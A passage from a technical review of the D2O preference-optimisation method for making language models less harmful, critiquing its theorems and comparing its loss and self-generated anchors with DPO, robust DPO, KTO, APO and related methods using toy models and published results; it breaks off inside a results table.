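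The definition suited Khalifa and colleagues, who wanted to control averages, such as the share of biographies about women. It is less obviously right for preferences, because someone might judge a model by its worst response or by how varied its responses are, and neither is an expected reward.

Another gap in the proof is that $\phi(p) - \phi(\mu)$ is a constant that no choice of policy can change, since $p$, $\mu$ and $r^*$ are all fixed. It becomes a training objective only when $\pi_\theta$ replaces $p$ in the reward formula and a developer fits the resulting reward to data, as in DPO. The lemma is a reasonable motivation for D2O's loss, but not a derivation of it from the constrained problem.

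### The claims in Theorem 1

The first version of the paper said that D2O is equivalent to learning a distribution-level preference model. In the published version, Theorem 1 says that D2O approximately learns such a model, and adds that this model is an upper bound on DPO's when α = β. With a single reference model, the bound is

$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[m]\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r(y) - \hat r(y_l)$$

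where $y$ comes from the policy and $y_l$ from the rejected responses.

Duan and colleagues also claim that the loss contains an implicit penalty, the Jeffrey divergence, and that it converges to the loss one would get with good positive responses in place of the model's samples. For the convergence claim, they suppose that a fraction γ of the samples are good and that the rest follow the same distribution as the rejected responses. If good responses have an average reward of $A$ and rejected ones $B$, the margin is

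$$\gamma A + (1-\gamma) B - B = \gamma\,(A - B)$$

As γ approaches 1, this margin approaches $A - B$, its value with only good samples. The algebra is correct, but the claim assumes that the samples become good, which is what training is supposed to achieve. In the main experiments, nearly all the samples came from the starting model, so γ could hardly change. The formula does show that harmful anchors of this kind shrink the margin without reversing it.

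### Where the bound fails

The proof of the bound uses Jensen's inequality, by which a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. Duan and colleagues apply it to σ without any condition on the margins, but σ is concave only where its argument is positive. A hypothetical example, not from their paper, shows the consequence. Suppose three-quarters of the pairs have a margin of −4 and the rest have a margin of +4, so the mean is −2.

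| | Using σ | Using log σ |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the mean margin | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Mean of the function over pairs | 0.259 | −3.02 |

The bound requires 0.119 to be at least 0.259.

The bound can also fail for a model that ranks almost every pair correctly. Policy P is usually slightly better than Q but occasionally much worse, and its mean margin over Q is zero. The left side of the bound is therefore 0.5, while the right side is P's probability of beating Q, which is 0.72.

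The bound holds if every margin is positive. If the margins are spread symmetrically around their mean, it holds when the mean is positive and reverses when the mean is negative. It is therefore most likely to hold late in training, once most rejected responses have low rewards, although a few very negative margins can still make it fail.

The right side of the bound is the average chance that a response from one distribution beats a response from the other, which is how Munos and colleagues define a preference between policies. The theorem therefore compares two definitions of a preference between distributions. Even if the bound were valid, giving higher numbers would not make one definition a better description of what people want. DPO also does not train on this average, because its loss averages log σ(m).

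### The version that always holds

The logarithm of σ is concave everywhere, so for any one model and set of responses

$$-\log \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[m]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

The averaged loss is never higher than the pairwise loss. Duan and colleagues state this version correctly in an appendix, where they call the pairwise loss an upper bound on D2O's loss. Because of the same inequality, estimates of the averaged loss from small groups are biased upward.

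When the margins do not vary too much, the gap between the two losses is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\bar m)\,\sigma(-\bar m)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where $\bar m$ is the mean margin. The pairwise loss is thus approximately the averaged loss plus a penalty for uneven margins, much as IPO is mIPO plus a variance term. Here, though, the penalty fades as the mean margin grows.

A lower loss value is not evidence of a better model. Consider two invented models, each with two anchors and one rejected response.

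| Model | Margins | Averaged loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 10 and −4 | 0.05 | 2.01 |
| Even | 2 and 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The uneven model has the lower averaged loss even though it gives the rejected response a higher reward than one of the anchors. A low pairwise loss guarantees a low averaged loss, but some pairs can be badly ranked even when the averaged loss is low. So if the inequality supports either method, it supports comparing pairs.

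Duan and colleagues also trained a DPO model on D2O's data and read its weaker results as empirical support for their bound. The results may well show that averaging helps, but they don't support the bound, because it concerns two functions evaluated on one model and the experiment compares two models trained with different losses.

### One weight per prompt or one per pair

The practical difference between the losses lies in their gradients. D2O has one weight per prompt, which is $\sigma(-\bar m)$ when α = β, so all its anchors get the same push. The pairwise loss instead weights each of the $K$ anchors by its own margin $m_i$, so those with low rewards get a larger push:

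$$-\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sigma(-m_i)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Having several anchors dilutes the gradient from a harmful sample under either loss, because the factor $1/K$ appears in both gradients. Duan and colleagues instead attribute this dilution to distribution-level learning.

At the start of training, every margin is zero and every weight is one half, so the two gradients are identical. They diverge only as the anchors' rewards begin to differ from one another.

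In an invented example, a prompt has three safe anchors and one harmful anchor that resembles the rejected response. Training has raised the reward of each safe anchor to +1 and lowered the reward of the rejected response to −2 and that of the harmful anchor to −3. This spread is plausible because, with β = 0.1 and responses of 200 tokens, the gap between the harmful and safe anchors is only 0.2 log units per token.

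| Anchor | Margin | Averaged: weight | Averaged: share of upward push | Pairwise: weight | Pairwise: share of upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each safe one | 3 | 0.12 | 25% | 0.05 | 5% |
| The harmful one | −1 | 0.12 | 25% | 0.73 | 84% |

Under the pairwise loss, most of the upward push goes to the harmful anchor because the model ranks it below the rejected response. With ten safe anchors and one harmful one, the harmful anchor would still get 61% of the push, compared with 9% under averaging. Averaging helps in this case, but it still makes the harmful anchor more likely, which only removing that anchor would avoid.

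Now suppose the fourth anchor is a careful answer that explains the danger and suggests an alternative. It has lost probability because it shares much of its wording with the rejected response, as in likelihood displacement. The numbers stay the same, but the pairwise loss now puts 84% of the upward push where it is most needed. The averaged loss gives this answer the same push as the three that are already secure. If the rewards of those three rise to +7, the averaged weight drops to 0.0015 and training on the prompt almost stops, even though the careful answer still ranks below the rejected one. Its pairwise weight would still be 0.73.

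Whether it is better to compare averages or pairs therefore depends on why some anchors have low rewards. Averaging limits the effect of these anchors on training, which helps if most of them are mistakes. But if most are good answers that the model is becoming less likely to produce, averaging hides which ones to reinforce. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that larger groups help mainly when labels are noisy.

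### Correcting for flipped labels

Averaging is not the only way to handle noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference label has the same known probability ε, below one half, of being the wrong way round. If $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ the loss with the labels swapped, their robust loss is

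$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, let $L$ be the loss for the true order and $L'$ the loss for the reverse. The observed order is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the expected value is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L' - \varepsilon L\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L$$

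On average, the flips cancel and the clean loss remains.

An earlier method, conservative DPO, instead adds the swapped loss with weight ε, which is a form of label smoothing. The gradients of the three losses differ only in the weight on each pair.

| Loss | Weight | At zero margin, ε = 0.2 | At very large margin, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conservative DPO | $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$ | 0.30 | −0.20 |
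| Robust DPO | $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.83 | 0.33 |

With ε = 0.2, conservative DPO widens the margin up to 1.39 and narrows it if it goes higher. Robust DPO pushes the margin up more strongly than ordinary DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO scored 0.83.

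Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, provided the policy is log-linear and the starting model covers the relevant features well. That is about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. Developers seldom know ε, so they would have to tune it on held-out data.

The weight of robust DPO also never falls to zero. As a single pair's margin grows, its loss decreases without limit. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded parameters, but a large language model can fit individual pairs closely. Gradient ascent collapses because its push never weakens. Robust DPO remained stable for the 1,000 steps of the IMDb test, but longer training might be riskier.

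### Flipped labels and harmful anchors

Robust DPO and D2O address different kinds of noise. Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels, which does not help when both answers in a pair are unsafe, because the label can still be correct. D2O addresses such pairs by discarding the preferred answer.

Harmful anchors are also less damaging than flipped labels at the same rate. At the start of training, when all weights are equal, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average push by $1-2\varepsilon$. Harmful anchors that follow the same distribution as the rejected responses multiply it by γ, the share of good anchors. With 40% noise, the push keeps 20% of its strength under flips and 60% with harmful anchors. The difference arises because a flip reverses the comparison, while a harmful anchor only makes it uninformative. This is an advantage of D2O's data, but it would apply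 equally to a pairwise loss on the same anchors.

D2O has less protection against noise on the rejected side, because it uses one rejected response per prompt and averages only over the anchors. Duan and colleagues argue that averaging limits the effect of noise, whereas a wrong label reverses DPO's gradient. A developer could in principle apply the robust correction to D2O's averaged margin, but the push against rejected responses would then never vanish.

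### Judging each pair separately

More recent corrections try to identify which labels are wrong. *PORT* (2026) groups methods for noisy preferences into label smoothing, filtering and reweighting. It criticizes smoothing for correcting every token in a response equally, even if only part of the response is badly annotated. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair during training.

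Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and sometimes reverse a label. Their method (Posterior Label Correction DPO) measures how unusual a pair's margin is compared with the running average, and converts this into three weights that sum to one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q_{\mathrm{clean}} \log \sigma(m) \;-\; q_{\mathrm{flip}} \log \sigma(-m) \;+\; q_{\mathrm{tie}} \log\big(1 + e^{|m|}\big)$$

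A high margin increases $q_{\mathrm{clean}}$, which reinforces the label. An unusually low margin increases $q_{\mathrm{flip}}$, which reverses the label, and a margin close to the average increases $q_{\mathrm{tie}}$, which discourages a strong preference for either response. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually mixes in the corrections, because the margins carry little information at first.

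For the invented prompt with four anchors, ordinary DPO raises the low-reward anchor most, averaging raises all four equally, and label correction would tend to lower the low-reward one. Lowering it would be the best outcome if the anchor is harmful and the worst if it is the careful answer.

When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, a flipped pair had a higher $q_{\mathrm{flip}}$ than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correction is therefore useful but far from reliable, and because its weights come from the policy's own margins, early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

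Even so, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. On four benchmarks with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, its average win rate was 59.0%. Removing the option to reverse labels lowered this to 51.6%, and only reducing the weight of uncertain pairs gave 53.4%. Cho and colleagues chose these four benchmarks because the effects were clearest there, so the differences may be smaller elsewhere.

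These results suggest that individual margins contain useful information even when labels are noisy, and averaging discards it. But Cho and colleagues worked with human-style preference pairs, not self-generated anchors, and Duan and colleagues did not include a noise-corrected pairwise loss as a baseline. Such a loss, trained on D2O's own anchors, would be a much stronger baseline than ordinary DPO.

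## How a model's own responses hold it in place

Duan and colleagues add self-generated responses to D2O to keep the model from collapsing as training lowers the probability of rejected responses. Whether this works depends on where the samples come from and how heavily they are weighted relative to the rejected response. The softmax function explains much of this dependence, although a real network adds complications.

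### The pull towards a sampled distribution

Suppose the anchors come from a distribution μ, and training raises their log-probability under the policy π. Raising one sampled response lifts its own logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that response's probability. Averaged over samples from μ, a step of size η changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(\mu_i - \pi_i)$$

A response gains probability if the policy π produces it less often than μ does, and loses probability if π produces it more often. The probabilities stop changing when π equals μ. This is gradient descent on the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$, which equals a constant minus the average log-probability under π of samples from μ.

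In the toy model, five steps of gradient ascent against C (the harmful answer) leave the policy refusing 94% of the time and giving B (the helpful answer) only 5% of the time. If μ is the original policy, a unit step on the anchors then lowers the logit of A (the refusal) by 0.44 and raises B's by 0.25. Because the original model gave the harmful answer 15% of the time, the unfiltered anchors also raise C's logit by 0.15, which preserves harmful behavior along with useful behavior.

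### Why fresh samples do not pull

If the anchors come from the current policy, μ equals π and the expected change is zero. This holds for any network, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes a programming error that follows from this. The error is to use the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own samples as a loss and differentiate it. The average is a correct estimate of the reverse KL divergence, but the reference model drops out of its derivative, and the rest averages to zero. In a small experiment with an explicit table of probabilities, this loss made the divergence grow over time, probably because random noise caused the parameters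 to drift.

An anchor therefore has to come from something other than the current policy, such as an earlier snapshot or the same model with a different prompt. A snapshot exerts no pull at first, but its pull grows as the policy moves away from it. Resampling too often would weaken the anchor, because recent samples hold the model in place less firmly than older ones. D2O relies on samples from the starting model to save computation, but this compromise also gives it a firmer anchor.

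Le Roux and colleagues prove a similar result for REINFORCE on stored data. Developers often subtract a constant $c$, called a baseline, from every reward. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{const} + R^{+}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{+} \| \pi) - R^{-}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{-} \| \pi) - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \| \pi)$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the good and bad samples weighted by the size of their rewards, and $R^{+}$ and $R^{-}$ are the total weights. A negative $c$ gives every sample the same bonus and pulls the policy towards μ. A positive $c$ pushes it away. When π equals μ, the baseline has no effect on the expected gradient. Apart from its sigmoid weight, D2O's gradient has this form, with no good samples, the rejected response in place of $\mu^{-}$, and $c = -\beta$.

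Le Roux and colleagues don't recommend this as a cure for instability. They argue that baselines, early stopping and KL penalties all gain stability by partly or wholly ignoring failures. For example, if a failure has a reward of −1 and the baseline is also −1, its net reward is zero and training ignores it. D2O takes its rejected responses from a separate dataset, so its self-generated anchors cancel the push against those responses only to the extent that the two are similar.

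### Adding a rejected response

D2O raises the anchors with weight β and lowers the rejected response with weight α. In the toy model, with C rejected, the two effects combine to

$$\Delta z = \eta\, w\,\big[\alpha\,(\mu - \mathbb{1}_C) + (\beta - \alpha)(\mu - \pi)\big]$$

where $w$ is the sigmoid weight and $\mathbb{1}_C$ is 1 for C and 0 for the other responses. The first term is a fixed push that does not depend on the current policy. The second is a restoring force, which grows as the policy leaves μ. Duan and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1, so the restoring force is zero.

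The anchors still help. Without them, each step adds the current probabilities to the logits, so the leading response gains more each time. With α = β, each step adds the original probabilities instead, so A's logit gains 0.50 and B's gains 0.30 at every step, however far the policy has moved. The table shows the result of five steps when μ is the original policy and each step gives the rejected response a unit push.

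| | A: refusal | B: helpful | C: harmful | D: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| No anchors | 94% | 5% | 0.007% | 0.3% |
| Anchors, β = α | 81% | 18% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Anchors, β = 2α | 69% | 29% | 0.08% | 1.5% |

The first step is the same in all three runs, because the anchors have no effect until the policy differs from μ. After that, anchors with β = α slow the narrowing but don't stop it. Refusals reach 92% after ten steps and keep rising.

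The sigmoid weight eventually slows training, but too late in the toy model. With β = 0.1, $w$ falls only from 0.50 to 0.37 over the five unit steps, and by the time it reaches 0.05 the policy refuses more than 99% of the time. Real responses have hundreds of tokens and much larger log-ratios, so the weight may fall far sooner.

With β = 2α, the policy approaches 70% refusals and 30% helpful answers. Once β exceeds about 6.7α, however, the anchors push the harmful answer's probability up more strongly than the rejected term pushes it down, and at β = 10α that probability settles at 5.6%. A developer could avoid this by removing harmful samples from the anchors.

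Duan and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the two weights and found 0.1 best for both. The benefits of a restoring force apparently did not outweigh its drawbacks in their experiments. They trained for a single pass with a small learning rate, which may have kept the policy close enough to its starting point without one.

Moving the anchors outside the logistic function changes the result. With NPO at β = 1 and the anchors' negative log-likelihood added as a separate loss with weight 1, the toy model settles at 58% refusals, 35% helpful answers, 1.1% harmful answers and 5.8% gibberish. The three responses that weren't rejected keep their original proportions exactly, because NPO's loss depends only on the probability of C, the rejected response, and for any fixed value of that probability the forward KL is lowest when the others stay in proportion. The retain loss that Zhang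 and colleagues combined with NPO has the same structure, but it uses existing data instead of the model's samples.

### What shared parameters change

In the toy model, every response has its own logit and the anchors cover all four, but a real model has far more possible responses than anyone could sample. Eleven anchors can keep unsampled responses from collapsing only because all responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of others that the network represents similarly.

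*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this overlap favours a response outside the data. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy that scores responses by their features starts by giving each a probability of one third. After one training step on a preference for the second response over the third, the probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. The second response has lost probability to the first even though it was preferred, much as "No" lost probability to "Yes".

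This outcome is desirable if the first response is the best answer, and Song and colleagues use the example to argue that likelihood displacement can be a form of generalisation. The same step does damage if that response is harmful. Anchors can also help or harm, because they protect whatever shares their features, good or bad.

Like DPO's preferred responses, anchors directly offset the downward push on a rejected response only up to the point where the two texts diverge. Distorted predictions in the rest of the rejected response may not matter in themselves, since the model will seldom write that text after training, but the damage can spread to other texts that depend on the same parameters.

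### Rehearsal and forgetting

The idea of using a network's own outputs to preserve what it has learned is much older than language model alignment. Neural networks tend to forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. Rehearsal counters this by mixing old examples into the new training data, but the old examples may no longer exist. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, which feeds random inputs to the trained network, records its outputs and uses the resulting input-output pairs in place of the missing examples.

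*Learning without Forgetting*, a 2016 paper by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, does the same with real inputs. It records the old network's outputs on images from the new task, then trains the network to preserve those outputs while it learns the new labels. D2O is closer to this method because its anchors are the old model's answers to the same provocative prompts as the rejected responses.

D2O's anchors cover only those 14,016 prompts, so any protection for mathematics or translation has to come through shared parameters. A developer worried about losing those abilities could also sample answers to ordinary prompts, which would be closer to pseudo-rehearsal.

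D2O's anchors are also noisier than those in Li and Hoiem's method, which stores the network's full output probabilities, a short list for a classifier. D2O stores eleven samples per prompt, so a response with a 5% chance of being sampled will be missing from all eleven 57% of the time. If each response had its own logit, training would then lower that response's probability as if the old model never produced it.

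### The claim of an implicit Jeffrey divergence

Theorem 1 of Duan and colleagues says that D2O's loss contains a hidden penalty on the Jeffrey divergence when both reference models are the same:

$$D_J(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This would be valuable, because the first term penalises gibberish and the second penalises the loss of any response the reference model gives. The main text and the appendix contradict each other about which term encourages exploration, but the proof has a more serious problem.

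The proof uses a different penalty for each side of the comparison. For the policy's samples, it maximises reward with a reverse KL penalty, as in DPO, and finds that the reward is a log-ratio. For the rejected responses, it switches to a forward KL penalty and says that a log-ratio follows in the same way. It does not. As Tang and Munos note, the best policy under a forward penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

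where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\lambda - \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*$, which contains no logarithm. The difference matters in practice. With the toy model's earlier rewards (+1 for the helpful answer, −1 for the harmful one and 0 for the others) and β = 0.1, the helpful answer gets 94% of the probability under the forward penalty, compared with 99.99% under the reverse one. The log-ratio that D2O uses for rejected responses belongs to the reverse penalty.

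The loss itself does not contain the full penalty either. If the samples come from the current policy, as the theory supposes, their average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This term enters the margin with a plus sign, so the loss falls as the policy moves away from the reference, whereas a penalty would make it rise. In practice the samples stay fixed during each step, so the term's expected gradient is zero and it neither pushes the policy away from the reference nor keeps it close.

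If the samples come from the frozen reference model instead, their average reward is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi)$, which is a real forward KL penalty and one half of the Jeffrey divergence. But with α = β, the push against the rejected response cancels the penalty's pull back towards the reference, and the toy model still moves towards refusing everything. Duan and colleagues' best defence is that they mean "implicit" as in DPO, where the KL penalty is part of the optimisation problem from which the loss is derived. Even in that sense, the proof supports only the reverse KL half of the divergence.

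### Anchors that teach

D2O's anchors come mostly from the model when it is given moral instructions, so μ differs from π at the start and the anchors change the model from the first step.

In the earlier case, instructions raise the toy model's helpful answers to 70% and cut harmful ones to 2%. Suppose the rest are 25% refusals and 3% gibberish. With these samples as anchors and α = β, five unit steps raise the probability of the helpful answer from 30% to 85%, whereas with uninstructed anchors it fell to 18%. The probability rises past the 70% in the samples because no restoring force stops it there.

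Researchers call this kind of training context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines it as minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0(X \mid C)$ is the original model's distribution over texts when it sees a context $C$, and $p_\theta(X)$ is the distribution of the trained model without it. This is the forward KL that anchors reduce. The context in that work was a prompt with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved well, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). The aim was to get the benefits of the prompt without having to include it every time.

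*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The model first answers using instructions and a scratchpad, then learns to produce its own final answer without either. On a benchmark for writing database queries, distilling training examples beat ordinary training on the same examples by 9%. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) applies the same definition to whole documents and aims to make the model behave as if the document were still in its prompt. Self-generated responses can thus contain information that the uninstructed model did not use or did not have.

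D2O in effect combines context distillation with training against rejected responses. With eleven different instructions, μ is the average of eleven distributions, and the policy learns a blend of them. The self-generated samples act as an anchor only for what the instructions leave unchanged, such as grammar and general knowledge. They change the policy's safety and tone, but can teach only what the model already does when instructed.

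### Holding the whole distribution with a KL penalty

Fresh samples can hold a model in place if they have different weights. The KL penalty in RLHF lowers each sampled response in proportion to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so responses that have become more common go down and those that have become rarer go up. With penalty strength λ, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_i = -\eta\lambda\,\pi_i\left(\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

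In the toy model after five steps without anchors, a unit step on this penalty raises the helpful answer's logit by 0.12, about half as much as frozen samples do. It raises the harmful answer's logit by only 0.0006, compared with 0.15 for frozen samples, because the factor $\pi_i$ is close to zero for responses that have nearly disappeared. This helps if the lost response was harmful but is a drawback if it was useful.

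Song and colleagues add this penalty to DPO because, they argue, DPO restrains the policy only on responses in its data. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third, and the first two both have a true reward of 0. With β = 0.1, a policy that gives each of them about 45.2% of the time has implicit rewards of −0.01, which are almost exactly right. The remaining 9.5% or so can all go to the third response, which makes the reverse KL infinite. A real language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, but the divergence can still be very large.

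Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), proposed by Song and colleagues, computes the DPO loss on stored preference pairs and the reverse KL on fresh samples from the model, which need no labels. On a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO ended 49 nats from the reference model, compared with 69 for DPO. Its win rate against reference summaries was 50.5%, compared with 44% for DPO. HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the data. When the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained on chat data, DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On summarisation, HyPO's win rate was lower than that of PPO, which also needs a reward model.

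Developers need to check that their code computes the penalty they intend. Tang and Munos show that differentiating a popular estimate of the reverse KL, used in the pseudocode for GRPO, gives the gradient of the forward KL instead. The policy still stays near the reference model, but it converges to a different optimum. Applying the estimate one token at a time adds another error, because it ignores how each token affects later ones.

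*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which extends DPO to other divergences, found that the reverse KL usually gave better alignment but less diverse output.

Another option needs no samples from a reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and score each response by the lowest adjusted probability that any of them gives it. A response therefore remains unlikely if only one policy gives it a high probability. This improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but generating text takes more compute because it requires running every policy.

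### Moving the reference point

The KL divergence can also act as a threshold instead of a penalty. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learn from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For an undesirable response with log-ratio $r$, the loss with default settings is

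$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big), \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

For a desirable response, $r$ and $z_0$ swap places. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so the reference point only affects how strongly each example counts. As the policy drifts and $z_0$ rises, undesirable responses reach the flat part of the curve sooner, and the push against them weakens.

D2O would behave almost identically to KTO if its anchors were always sampled from the current policy. With α = β, the anchors' average log-ratio would then be $z_0$ and their expected gradient would be zero. The loss would become $-\log\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$, which is KTO's loss for undesirable responses with a logarithm added. The anchors would slow the rejected response's loss of probability but would not affect which responses gain that probability.

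The logarithm matters when labels are noisy. KTO omits it, so the gradient also vanishes when the policy strongly favours an undesirable response, and examples that look mislabelled have almost no effect on training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, adding the logarithm lowered its score on the GSM8K maths problems from 53.5 to 42.5. Removing the reference point instead lowered it to 49.5. The model was trained on both desirable and undesirable responses, so these results may not hold for training on rejected responses alone.

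KTO estimates $z_0$ without sampling from the policy, which would be slow. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They say one can set $z_0$ to zero when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses.

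### Fixing the direction of each response

DPO's loss leaves open whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose losses that settle this. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, two of them are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

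APO-zero raises the preferred response above its reference probability and lowers the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. The right choice depends on how good the preferred response is compared with the model's usual output. If a model's answers typically score 9 out of 10, training it to imitate a preferred answer that scores 8 makes the model worse.

To test this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three kinds of pairs from the same prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

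| Preferred responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revisions of the model's answers | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Mostly from weaker models | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| The better of two answers by the model itself | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |

The first two rows fit the theory, and the methods ranked in the same order on a later version of the benchmark. The third row is the most relevant to self-generated anchors, but its result is the least clear. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero there because its best checkpoint gained 4.65, compared with 3.65 for APO-down, although APO-down did better on average.

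This ambiguity makes sense for self-generated responses. An uninstructed sample is, on average, exactly as good as the model's usual output, so making it more likely protects against drift but doesn't improve quality. An instructed sample may be better than the usual output, in which case making it more likely can improve the model. By this reasoning, D2O's upward push depends on its instructions for any improvement beyond removing the rejected responses.

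### Anchoring to a set of plausible tokens

In tasks with correct answers, a KL penalty discourages confidence even when the model is right. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate method also abbreviated APO, applies its anchor only after mistakes. When a sampled solution fails, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens and raises the combined probability of the reference model's eight most likely alternatives at that position. On 1,000 competition maths problems, the eight most likely tokens included the written solution's token 97.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the single most likely token.

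This protects the set's combined probability but not the balance within it. The gradient of the combined probability raises each token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative still gains most. In the toy model, an anchor set of A, B and D would add nothing, because raising their total is the same as lowering C. The method can prevent probability from moving to tokens outside the set, and it improved accuracy on a single attempt by up to 6% over baselines with a KL penalty. Standard training usually lowers the success rate over many attempts, which depends on diversity, and the method recovered 1.5–3.3% of that rate.

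## What experiments show about each ingredient

D2O differs from ordinary DPO in several ways, so comparing the two methods does not show which difference matters. Ablation experiments, which remove one ingredient at a time, suggest that the moral instructions used to generate the samples produced most of the improvement.

### The main experiment

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts, with eleven samples for each, and tested it on 1,582 others. One reward model scored the answers for harmfulness, another for helpfulness, and a general one for overall quality. GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared each model's answers with Alpaca's. MMLU measured general knowledge.

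| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| Fine-tuning on human-preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% | 33.20 |
| Fine-tuning on the self-generated responses | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% | 27.03 |
| Gradient ascent on rejected responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% | 38.63 |
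| DPO on 14,016 human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% | 38.61 |
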